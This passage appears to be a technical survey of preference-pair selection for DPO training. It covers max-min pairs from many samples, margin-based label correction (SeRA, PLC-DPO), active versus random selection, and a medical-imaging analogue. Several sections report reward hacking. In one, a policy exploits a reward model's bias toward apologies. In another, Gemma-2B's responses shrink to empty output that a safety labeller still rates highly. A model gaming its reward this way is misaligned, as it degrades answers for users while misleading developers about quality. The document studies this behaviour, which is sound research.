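The win rate fell by 3.2 points, from 45.2% in the researchers' own run with five samples to 42.0% with 400. The paper's main comparison makes the decline look larger because it uses an earlier paper's result of 48.2% for five samples. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 3.2-point difference alone could be due to chance. However, all three runs with 60 or more samples ended below the runs with five and 20, and none of the other three policies improved steadily. It seems fairly clear that extra samples bring no benefit under this rule, but less clear that they do harm.

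### Seven positions on the reward scale

To find better pairs, the researchers generated 200 responses per prompt and proceeded as follows.

1. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt.
2. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$.
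3. They formed all 21 possible pairs of these seven, with the higher-scoring response as chosen.
4. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 resulting datasets. With four starting policies, this made 84 trained models.

For example, if the scores for a prompt have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is the one whose score is closest to 0.10.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the responses at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a win rate of 48.18%. The much narrower pair of $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$ gave 34.63%. The researchers then repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt:

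| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42% | not possible |

The problem comes mostly from the choice of rejected response. Rejecting the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate by 7 points in one column and 11 in the other. Using the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ as the preferred response, instead of the highest-scoring one, had no consistent effect.

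When the chosen response had the highest score, rejecting the response at $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ or $\mu$ gave results within a point of each other, so the researchers overstate the importance of $\mu-2\sigma$ when they call it crucial. It seems enough for the rejected response to be neither the very lowest-scoring one nor nearly as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst, which also suggests some freedom in choosing the rejected response.

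The researchers also tried positions three and four standard deviations from the mean, with 200 samples per prompt. The results hardly differed from those for the highest and lowest scores, and the researchers conclude that going beyond two standard deviations gains nothing. But the lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average only about $2.7\sigma$ below the mean, so the response closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ is nearly always the lowest-scoring one, and the test mostly repeats the max-min run. The win rates were 43.1% for the lowest score, 43.6% for $\mu-4\sigma$ and 44.1% for $\mu-3\sigma$, which suggests that results vary by about a point between runs on nearly the same data.

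### The best of all samples against the worst of five

The paper's practical rule uses the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. As $n$ grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays about the same. All four policies improved steadily under this rule as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, the win rate also rose before levelling off.

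The researchers describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five averages $\mu-1.16\sigma$, which is closer to $\mu-\sigma$, but the results above suggest that this makes little difference. The 49.1% they report for their method with 400 samples also seems to come from the run that rejected the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the worst of five, since both that figure and the raw win rate beside it match that run.

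The 49.1% result is 3.9 points higher than that of max-min pairs from five samples, but it requires generating and scoring 80 times as many responses, or about 24 million for UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts. The researchers also tested the practical rule on four academic benchmarks, where using 200 samples instead of five changed each score by less than a point. The extra samples may therefore mainly improve the qualities that judges of chat benchmarks reward.

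### What selection does to random scoring errors

An obvious suspect for the decline is the reward model's own error. The response with the highest score is likely to be one that the model overrates, and with more samples there are more chances for a large error. A simple model shows how this works. Let the score of a response be

$$S = Q + E$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the scoring error. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to any score, on average:

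$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S] = \mathbb{E}[E\mid S] = \frac{S}{2}$$

With five samples, the highest score averages 1.64, of which 0.82 is quality and 0.82 is error. With 200 samples, it averages 3.88, of which 1.94 is quality and 1.94 is error. The reward model overrates the highest-scoring response by more than twice as much as before, but that response's quality has increased by as much as the error. The lowest-scoring response is likewise worse than before, though its quality is not as low as its score.

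Labels therefore become more reliable with more samples. If the scores of two responses differ by $D$, the difference in their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of $D/2$ and a standard deviation of 1. The label is wrong when that difference is negative:

$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table lists this model's predicted error rates alongside the measured win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

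| Pair | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| two random responses | 25% | 31.9% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$ | 24% | 34.6% |
| best and worst of 5 | 8% | 45.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ | 0.2% | 48.2% |
| best and worst of 200 | 0.02% | 43.1% |

In the first four rows, the win rate rises as wrong labels become less common, but the gap in quality also widens and could be the cause. The last row has the fewest predicted errors but a lower win rate than the two rows above it. Random scoring errors of this kind cannot explain that decline.

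### Why the extremes might do harm

The researchers blame overfitting. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 400, the training loss fell lower but the win rate did not improve. They argue that the score gap between the best and worst response grows roughly as

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

and that a large gap saturates the logistic function in the DPO loss, which leaves little to learn. The loss contains the policy's implicit rewards, however, not the reward model's scores. Even if ArmoRM's scores did enter the loss, margins as small as those in Huang and Goyal's experiments would not saturate it, since the logistic function of 0.04 is 0.51.

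The loss curves are better evidence than the derivation. They show that the policy easily learns to separate extreme pairs, as it did with GPT-4o's responses in the safety experiments, but not which feature it uses to do so.

The lowest-scoring responses may be broken ones that stop mid-sentence, repeat themselves or switch language. If 1% of a policy's responses fail this way, the worst of five is a failure for about 5% of prompts, and the worst of 200 for about 87%. The labels on such pairs are correct, but the pairs mainly teach the policy to avoid something it rarely does. This would explain why replacing the lowest-scoring response helped so much, but it is a guess, because the paper does not describe those responses.

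The reward model may also be systematically biased. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to exploit this during reinforcement learning and kept apologizing until training collapsed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes more generally that a spurious part of the score can correlate with true quality in the preference data but stop correlating with it later. Optimizing the score can then favour responses that are high only in the spurious part.

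A rare feature with a large effect on the score is enough to make the quality of the top-scoring response rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose the earlier model holds, except that 1% of responses contain a phrase that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the quality. Any response with the phrase then outscores every response without it. The expected quality of the top-scoring response is 0.8 with five samples, 1.1 with 20 and 0.6 with 200. Extra samples provide better responses to choose from, but they also make it more likely that at least one contains the phrase, and by 200 samples the deterioration this causes outweighs the improvement.

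This is a case of reward over-optimization, the term the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses when optimizing an imperfect score first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. But a bias at the top of the scale is probably not the main cause here, because using the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ instead of the highest-scoring one did not consistently help. A bias that pushes acceptable responses to the bottom would fit the results better. For example, if the reward model severely penalized expressions of doubt, the lowest-scoring of 200 responses would often be an honest, hesitant answer, and the policy would learn to sound certain.

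*Finding the Sweet Spot* did not measure label accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The labels are right if the lowest-scoring responses are broken, but many could be wrong if the reward model is biased against harmless features. Someone would have to read a sample of the pairs to find out.

### Measured accuracy at the extremes

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures label accuracy for best-and-worst pairs from hundreds of samples. The closest study is *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), which trained reward models on best-and-worst pairs and used GPT-4 to check the labels on pairs of summaries. The labels agreed with GPT-4 more often as the number of samples increased to 64, which is what the model of random errors predicts. The researchers saw no downturn but warn that one could appear with more samples.

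The reward model's accuracy on human preferences also depended on how the pairs were chosen. It started at 70.9%. Training on its own labels for random pairs lowered this to 70.2%, while training on the best and worst of 64 responses raised it to 72.5%. Pairing the best response with a random one lowered it to 69.5%, so the gain depended on including the worst response. These results are for reward models, and pairs that work well for training a reward model may not work well for training a policy.

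Pace and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited samples, a label is correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the base model's preference probabilities. If every probability is within 0.1 of the true value, at least 80% of the labels are correct. The guarantee requires this accuracy on every pair, even unusual ones, so a single phrase that causes a large error can break the condition. It also assumes that in some pair, one response is certain to be preferred.

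The measurements support the idea that extreme responses are unusual. The selected responses became less probable under the policy as the number of samples rose. Removing some of the least probable pairs from the training data made the reward model better at picking good responses.

More recent work has checked the top-scoring response against known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then tried a correction, which they call caution. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal state on the policy's ordinary responses. Its prediction error $\alpha$ is large for unusual responses, and the method subtracts it from the score:

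$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives the share of selected answers that were correct.

| Test | Reward model, best result at any number of samples | Reward model, 512 samples | With caution, 512 samples | Caution alone, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
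| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The top-scoring answer got worse with more samples on all three tests, which independent normal errors could not cause. The chosen response in a max-min pair from the 512 answers to a GSM8K problem would be wrong 28.5% of the time. On the two harder tests, choosing the least unusual answer without the reward model worked better than using the reward model, with or without the correction.

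Formatting probably explains part of the fall. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long and methodical, but it used the wrong person's amount of laundry in a calculation and left out the required final line. The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard is lower than guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, so many of the selected answers may have lacked a readable final answer. This is still a failure of selection, because the prompt asked for that format. Yu and colleagues did not examine the lowest-scoring answers or train a policy on pairs.

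Ranking two very good responses is also difficult for reward models. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks for each response. Rubric scores agreed with the reference judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, so 40.3% does not mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Refining the rubrics by comparing several pairs of excellent responses raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%.

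They also derive how much such errors matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose the scores rank responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the response that the scores place at $u$. The trained policy's expected win rate against its starting version is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the highest-scoring tenth of responses has 63% of the total weight, and the lowest-scoring tenth has less than 0.01%. For a policy that optimizes the scores directly, as the formula assumes, mistakes among the lowest-scoring responses should therefore hardly matter. This need not contradict *Finding the Sweet Spot*, because in DPO on max-min pairs the lowest-scoring response is half of every training example. The low win rate of 28.42% from pairing the two highest positions fits the finding that labels are least reliable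 among very good responses.

### Scoring errors over repeated rounds

Drawing more samples moves the selected responses further from the reward model's training data, as does each further round of policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tracked the resulting errors over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the preference labels and served as the standard of quality. In each round, the researchers labelled new responses from the latest policy, trained a small reward model on the labels, and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy by reinforcement learning.

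In the first round, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true score eventually collapsed. The gap narrowed over later rounds as the reward models were trained on newer responses, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a small gap remained. The best results came from keeping all the earlier labels and restarting the policy from its supervised fine-tuned version each round.

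Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse. After that policy over-optimized in the second round, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though each round used a new reward model with fresh labels. The inherited errors persisted after the reward model that caused them had been replaced. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's responses becoming less varied. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model often lacks both safeguards, since the labeller never improves and the policy never restarts. However, the models in this experiment were very small and were not trained with DPO.

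Fresh labels are expensive, so some researchers update the reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the original labels but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. Retraining this way improved results in summarization and chat, but it cannot help with responses missing from the original data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead trains the reward model on comparisons between responses from before and after each policy update. If the newer response is labelled better by default, an update that made the policy worse will also mislead the reward model.

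Before training, a developer can at least test the reward model on the kind of responses it will label. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises but the responses don't really improve. For max-min pairs, the test should include the highest- and lowest-scoring of many samples, since a random sample will contain few responses this extreme.

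*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after repeated DPO with one reward model. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little, and scores on TruthfulQA did not decline systematically. But these benchmarks would not reveal a growing preference for long or overconfident answers, just as general benchmarks did not reveal the harm in the safety experiments described earlier.

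## Selecting pairs by the model's own margin, or at random

A developer can select pairs without a reward model by using the policy's own reward margin, which is the difference between its implicit rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. A large positive margin means that the policy's ranking matches the label, and a negative margin means that it ranks the responses in the opposite order. The developer can drop the pairs with the lowest margins or reverse their labels.

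The policy learns from many similar pairs, so its margin can be more reliable than any single label. The margin can help identify random errors, which contradict the labels on similar pairs, but not systematic errors, which also appear in those labels.

The length-biased labeller from the first section illustrates the difference. Suppose the true quality gap is 0.5 in every pair, the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and the policy has learned the labeller's preferences exactly.

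| Labeller | Treatment of the pairs | Wrong labels | Labels favouring the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbiased | keep all | 38% | 50% |
| unbiased | keep the 70% with the highest margins | 11% | 50% |
| unbiased | reverse labels with negative margins | 0% | 50% |
| adds 1.5 for length | keep all | 43% | 81% |
| adds 1.5 for length | keep the 70% with the highest margins | 37% | 100% |
| adds 1.5 for length | reverse labels with negative margins | 50% | 100% |

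With the biased labeller, the pairs with the lowest margins are those in which it happened to choose the shorter response. About 70% of those labels are correct. Dropping the lowest 30% of pairs removes all of them, leaving the policy with no training pairs in which the shorter response is preferred. The error rate still falls from 43% to 37%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would think the selection had worked. Reversing the labels is worse, because it makes correct labels wrong.

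### Keeping the pairs that the policy agrees with

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, make the case for selecting by margin. Their method combines labelled pairs from an existing dataset with self-generated ones:

1. The policy trains on the whole dataset with DPO.
2. The algorithm computes the policy's margin for every labelled pair and keeps the 70% with the highest margins.
3. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm pairs the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, as in DICE.
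4. The algorithm keeps the self-generated pairs with the largest margins, enough to bring the training set back to its original size.
5. The policy trains on the combined set, with its previous version as the reference model. Steps 2 to 5 then run once more.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval prompts against each policy's supervised fine-tuned version, as judged by Claude 3. Iterative DPO trains repeatedly on the original pairs. The policies in the last column also trained on more data, with nearly seven times as many self-generated pairs as in standard SeRA.

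| Policy | DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA | SeRA with more self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 55.1% | 64.5% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 53.0% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 77.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.4% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 92.7% |

SeRA clearly helped the two small policies, but with the same amount of data it did slightly worse than iterative DPO on Mistral-7B. These win rates are not length-controlled. Selection alone, without self-generated pairs, had a smaller effect. With TinyLlama, it raised the win rate over iterative DPO from 63.0% to 65.4% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.6% to 61.0% on a summarization dataset.

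Ko and colleagues also claim that selecting pairs by margin keeps the policy from learning irrelevant features such as length. They trained TinyLlama on UltraFeedback with several selection rules and measured how closely the implicit reward of the chosen responses followed GPT-4's ratings and response length. Selecting by margin gave the weakest relation to length and kept the relation to GPT-4's ratings as strong as it was without selection. Selecting by the gap in GPT-4's ratings did not reduce the relation to length.

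This is evidence against the worry in the illustration, though it comes from one small model. The researchers' explanation is less convincing. They argue that neural networks learn the main pattern first and spurious features later, so an early policy's margins mostly reflect real preferences. But they also cite work in which DPO-like methods pick up features according to how simple and common they are. Length is both simple and common, so an early policy may well have learned it already.

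TinyLlama, Pythia and Mistral selected largely the same pairs by margin. The overlaps in the paper imply that any two models shared at least 90% of their selected pairs, compared with 70% for random selections. The margin therefore measures something about the data, not the quirks of one model. That could be a clear difference in quality between the responses, but it could also be a bias in the labels, since all three models had learned from the same ones.

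The researchers do include a safeguard against the policy's own bias. From the third round of training, the implicit reward combines what the policy learned in each of the last two rounds:

$$r_t(x,y) = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} + \gamma\log\frac{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-3}(y\mid x)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the value they used, about 97% of the selected pairs were the same as without the safeguard. The safeguard can smooth out quirks specific to one round, but it doesn't remove a bias that the policy learned in both rounds. The agreement between successive models in CREAM has the same limitation.

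SeRA also computes its margins on pairs that the policy has already trained on. Training raises the margin of every pair it uses, including the mislabelled ones, so a memorized error looks like a correct label. When the researchers swapped 20% or 40% of UltraFeedback's labels at random, SeRA still did better than the other methods on most benchmarks, and its lead over DPO was larger than on the original data.

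### Reversing labels that the policy rejects

Discarding a mislabelled pair wastes it, since the reversed label would be correct. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore use the margin to treat each label as partly clean, partly flipped and partly a tie. They first standardize the margin $m$ by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. The result, $z$, determines three weights that add up to one:

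$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto a_c\,e^{z/\tau_d}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto a_f\,e^{-z/\tau_d}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_t\,e^{-|z|/\tau_t}$$

The constants $a_c$, $a_f$ and $a_t$ are starting weights, and $\tau_d$ and $\tau_t$ set how strongly the margin counts. The loss mixes three terms:

$$L = -\,q_{\text{clean}}\log\sigma(m) \;-\; q_{\text{flip}}\log\sigma(-m) \;+\; q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

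The first term is the ordinary DPO loss and the second is the DPO loss with the label reversed. The third pulls the margin towards zero. If all the constants are 1, a pair with $z=-1$ puts 79% of the weight on the reversed-label term and 11% on each of the other two. CREAM also trains on each label and its reverse, but it uses the same two weights for the whole dataset.

Early in training the margin contains little information, so the method starts with plain DPO. It then phases in the corrected loss, giving it more influence on pairs where one weight clearly dominates. Without these precautions, Qwen2.5-1.5B won 48.9% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for the full method. Removing the reversed term lowered the average to 51.6%, while removing the tie term lowered it to 57.6%.

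The small role of the tie term follows from the formulas. Unless $a_t$ is larger than the other two starting weights, the tie weight cannot be the largest of the three. A pair whose $z$ is near zero then tends to have no dominant weight, so it gets mostly ordinary DPO.

PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of policy, training dataset and benchmark, while the next-best method won 55.5%. Most of the gain came from two of the four datasets. On the other two, whose labels were fairly clean, PLC-DPO won 50.6% and 50.2%. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in those two datasets, its win rates against DPO trained on the same flipped labels rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. A reward model judged nearly all of these comparisons, and most results come from single runs.

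### Whether the corrections confirm themselves

Cho and colleagues recognize that a policy that corrects its own training labels may reinforce its early mistakes. They report several checks:

- With 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time.
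- On 8,000 held-out pairs with their original labels, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. The flip weight ranked a disputed pair above an undisputed one 78% of the time.
- Extending the plain-DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the flip weight identified the flipped labels. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, the delay should have helped.
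- The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all the correction.

The method also has an advantage over SeRA here because, in the main experiments, the policy sees each pair only once and so has not trained on it before computing its margin.

These checks give good evidence that the method can find random errors. The researchers flipped the labels at random, so the checks don't test what happens when the policy has learned a bias from its labels. The separate reward model helps a little, but it also judged the win rates and may share biases, such as one toward long answers. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

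Even with random flips, the correction is imprecise. Unflipped pairs were four times as common as flipped ones, so they received over 60% of the total flip weight. Some of their original labels were probably wrong, so part of that weight was justified. But standardizing the margin always puts some pairs below average, so a small positive margin can count as evidence against a correct label.

### Active selection against random pairs

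Researchers can also use the margin to select pairs before anyone labels them. Its sign doesn't matter at that stage because neither response has been marked as chosen. A separate labeller decides which response is better, so a bias in the policy can affect which pairs are labelled but not the labels they get. Choosing which examples to label is called active learning, and it aims to get more out of each label.

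Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared one such method with random selection in online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. The active method works in two stages:

1. It estimates the policy's entropy on each prompt, which measures how spread out the policy's responses are, and keeps the prompts with the highest values.
2. For those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

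Both methods used the same number of labels. The paper calls the active method uncertainty-based, but only the first stage fits that description. The second stage selects the pairs about which the policy is most certain, where a label that agrees with the policy adds little. The entropy estimate is also questionable because it averages the negative log-probability of whole responses, and the printed formula does not divide by length. Prompts that call for long answers will therefore tend to rank high.

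The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The labellers included three reward models and, in other runs, three versions of GPT-5. Of the reward models, DeBERTa is small and weak, Skywork-Reward-V2 is much stronger, and Beaver-7B specializes in safety. The labeller also judged the policy's win rate against its supervised fine-tuned version, so a high win rate shows only that the policy learned to produce responses that the labeller prefers. To check for damage, the researchers measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

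The table shows six of the 27 settings, with standard deviations over three runs. The benchmark changes are in percentage points.

| Task | Policy | Labeller | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9% | 75.9 ± 20.2% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | DeBERTa | 97.9 ± 1.3% | 96.7 ± 1.4% | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
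| harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5 ± 2.7% | 72.0 ± 1.9% | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| general instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0% | 43.9 ± 34.1% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| general instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

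Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate. Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 labeller. Oh and colleagues describe the benefit of active selection as negligible, but with the best labellers it seems to have done harm.

Active selection was also much slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. Much of the extra time goes into generating and scoring responses that the method then discards. Active selection would add less time for a developer who already samples many responses per prompt. Expensive human labels could also justify some extra computation, but only if the selection made better use of them.

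The apparent exception is Gemma-2B with the Beaver labeller, where benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random pairs but stayed level under active selection. This result may be due to a single collapsed run, because the standard deviation of 15.9 points is what we would expect if one of the three runs had lost about 28 points and the other two almost nothing.

Active selection did not reliably prevent such collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 settings with random pairs and in three with active selection, including Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa in the table. If each drop reflects about one failed run, then roughly six of 81 runs failed with random pairs and three of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models, but they don't recommend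 it as a default because of its overhead.

### Rising win rates and falling ability

The runs with weak labellers also show that a model can have a high win rate even when its benchmark accuracy has fallen. With DeBERTa as the labeller for harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of comparisons after training on random pairs, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The spread across runs was small, so this result did not come from one unusual run. When asked what naphthalene does, Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same labeller, responded with a claim about an election.

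In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the responses shrank until nothing was left:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | not reported |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | over 70% |

An empty response is harmless, so a labeller that judges mostly on safety may well rank it above a clumsy answer. Once all the responses are empty, no method of choosing pairs can help, because the two responses in every pair are identical.

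The damage depended on the task as well as the labeller. On helpfulness, random pairs labelled by DeBERTa gave win rates of 89% to 96%, and benchmark accuracy rose slightly for all three policies. On general instructions, even with Skywork, a strong labeller, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points for all three policies with random pairs and for two of them with active selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because the policy's own responses already provide informative pairs, but they didn't test this directly. They tried only one active method, on policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and didn't measure label accuracy.

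### Random pairs with a weak judge of images

One study did measure how often the labels were wrong, but it used medical images rather than language. In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline organs, and the model proposed up to 32 outlines for each image. The judge was a second segmentation model, trained on a handful of labelled images, which scored each proposal by how much it overlapped with the judge's own outline. The judge's mistakes are therefore partly systematic, unlike the random flips in the tests of SeRA and PLC-DPO.

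The researchers compared four ways of forming pairs on chest X-rays, using a weak starting model trained on two labelled images and a weak judge trained on three. The scores measure overlap with the true outline, where 1 is perfect, and the ranges are standard deviations over three draws of the labelled images.

| Chosen and rejected outline | Best score during training | Late-training average |
|---|---|---|
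| judge's favourite, model's current outline | 0.599 ± 0.006 | 0.503 ± 0.041 |
| judge's favourite, random lower-ranked one | 0.604 ± 0.002 | 0.565 ± 0.011 |
| judge's favourite, next one that scores clearly lower | 0.604 ± 0.010 | 0.582 ± 0.014 |
| two random outlines, in the judge's order | 0.608 ± 0.019 | 0.594 ± 0.015 |

The starting model scored 0.558, so pairing the judge's favourite with the current outline eventually made the model worse. Random pairs had the best late average, but their lead over the third rule is within the error bars. Their lead over the first rule, 0.594 against 0.503, is much clearer.

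Wrong labels probably explain part of that difference. The judge's favourite was worse than the model's current outline in 22% of validation images, but worse than a random lower-ranked outline in only 11%. The error rate for two random outlines is unknown. It could be higher, since the two may be close in quality, but random pairs don't always put the judge's favourite in the chosen position.

The advantage of random pairs did not hold in general. The next table compares late-training averages across all conditions, including a second dataset of heart scans.

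| Images | Starting model | Judge | Random pairs | Favourite against random | Wrong labels, favourite against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest | weak | weak | 0.594 ± 0.015 | 0.565 ± 0.011 | 11% |
| chest | weak | strong | 0.642 ± 0.003 | 0.679 ± 0.007 | 7% |
| chest | strong | weak | 0.730 ± 0.008 | 0.729 ± 0.017 | 20% |
| chest | strong | strong | 0.717 ± 0.002 | 0.743 ± 0.009 | 20% |
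| heart | weak | weak | 0.495 ± 0.004 | 0.482 ± 0.018 | 33% |
| heart | weak | strong | 0.595 ± 0.034 | 0.695 ± 0.006 | 13% |
| heart | strong | weak | 0.568 ± 0.010 | 0.645 ± 0.009 | 30% |
| heart | strong | strong | 0.619 ± 0.011 | 0.720 ± 0.010 | 11% |

Random pairs did worse than pairs chosen by the model's own margin with every strong judge. With a weak judge, random pairs did somewhat better in one condition, about the same in two, and much worse in the fourth, where 30% of the labels for the margin-chosen pairs were wrong. So a weak judge alone is not enough reason to choose pairs at random.

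Changing the loss helped more than changing how pairs were chosen. Ordinary DPO gives more influence to pairs of outlines that differ over a large area, so one badly mislabelled pair can harm training a lot. Kalisch and colleagues divide by the area of disagreement to correct for this. On chest X-rays with the weak model and weak judge, this raised the late average to about 0.62 with either way of choosing pairs.

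It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. An outline can be checked pixel by pixel against a correct answer, while most requests to a language model have many good answers. The proposals were mostly small edits of one outline, such as filling holes or shifting a boundary, whereas two sampled answers can differ in nearly every word. The models also learned from a few images over many passes. The reason for caution about top-ranked responses may still apply, because if one labeller picks every winner, the mistakes it tends to rate highly will appear repeatedly in the chosen responses.

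### Designing the comparisons in advance

Random selection has one clear merit when the labeller is biased. It uses neither the labels nor the policy's margins, so it can't favour pairs that confirm the bias. Han and colleagues, whose work on distant embeddings came up earlier, also select pairs before anyone labels them, but they try to do better than chance. They choose how often to sample each possible pair so as to minimize a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one:

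$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \;\le\; \frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big), \qquad \Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes it, and $\hat\pi_n$ is the policy after DPO on $n$ labels. As before, $g$ describes how informative a comparison is about each of the policy's parameters. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ sums the information that the design $D$ can provide about them, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its generalized inverse. The matrix $I$ measures how much each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other method of learning from the same comparisons can do better by more than a constant factor.

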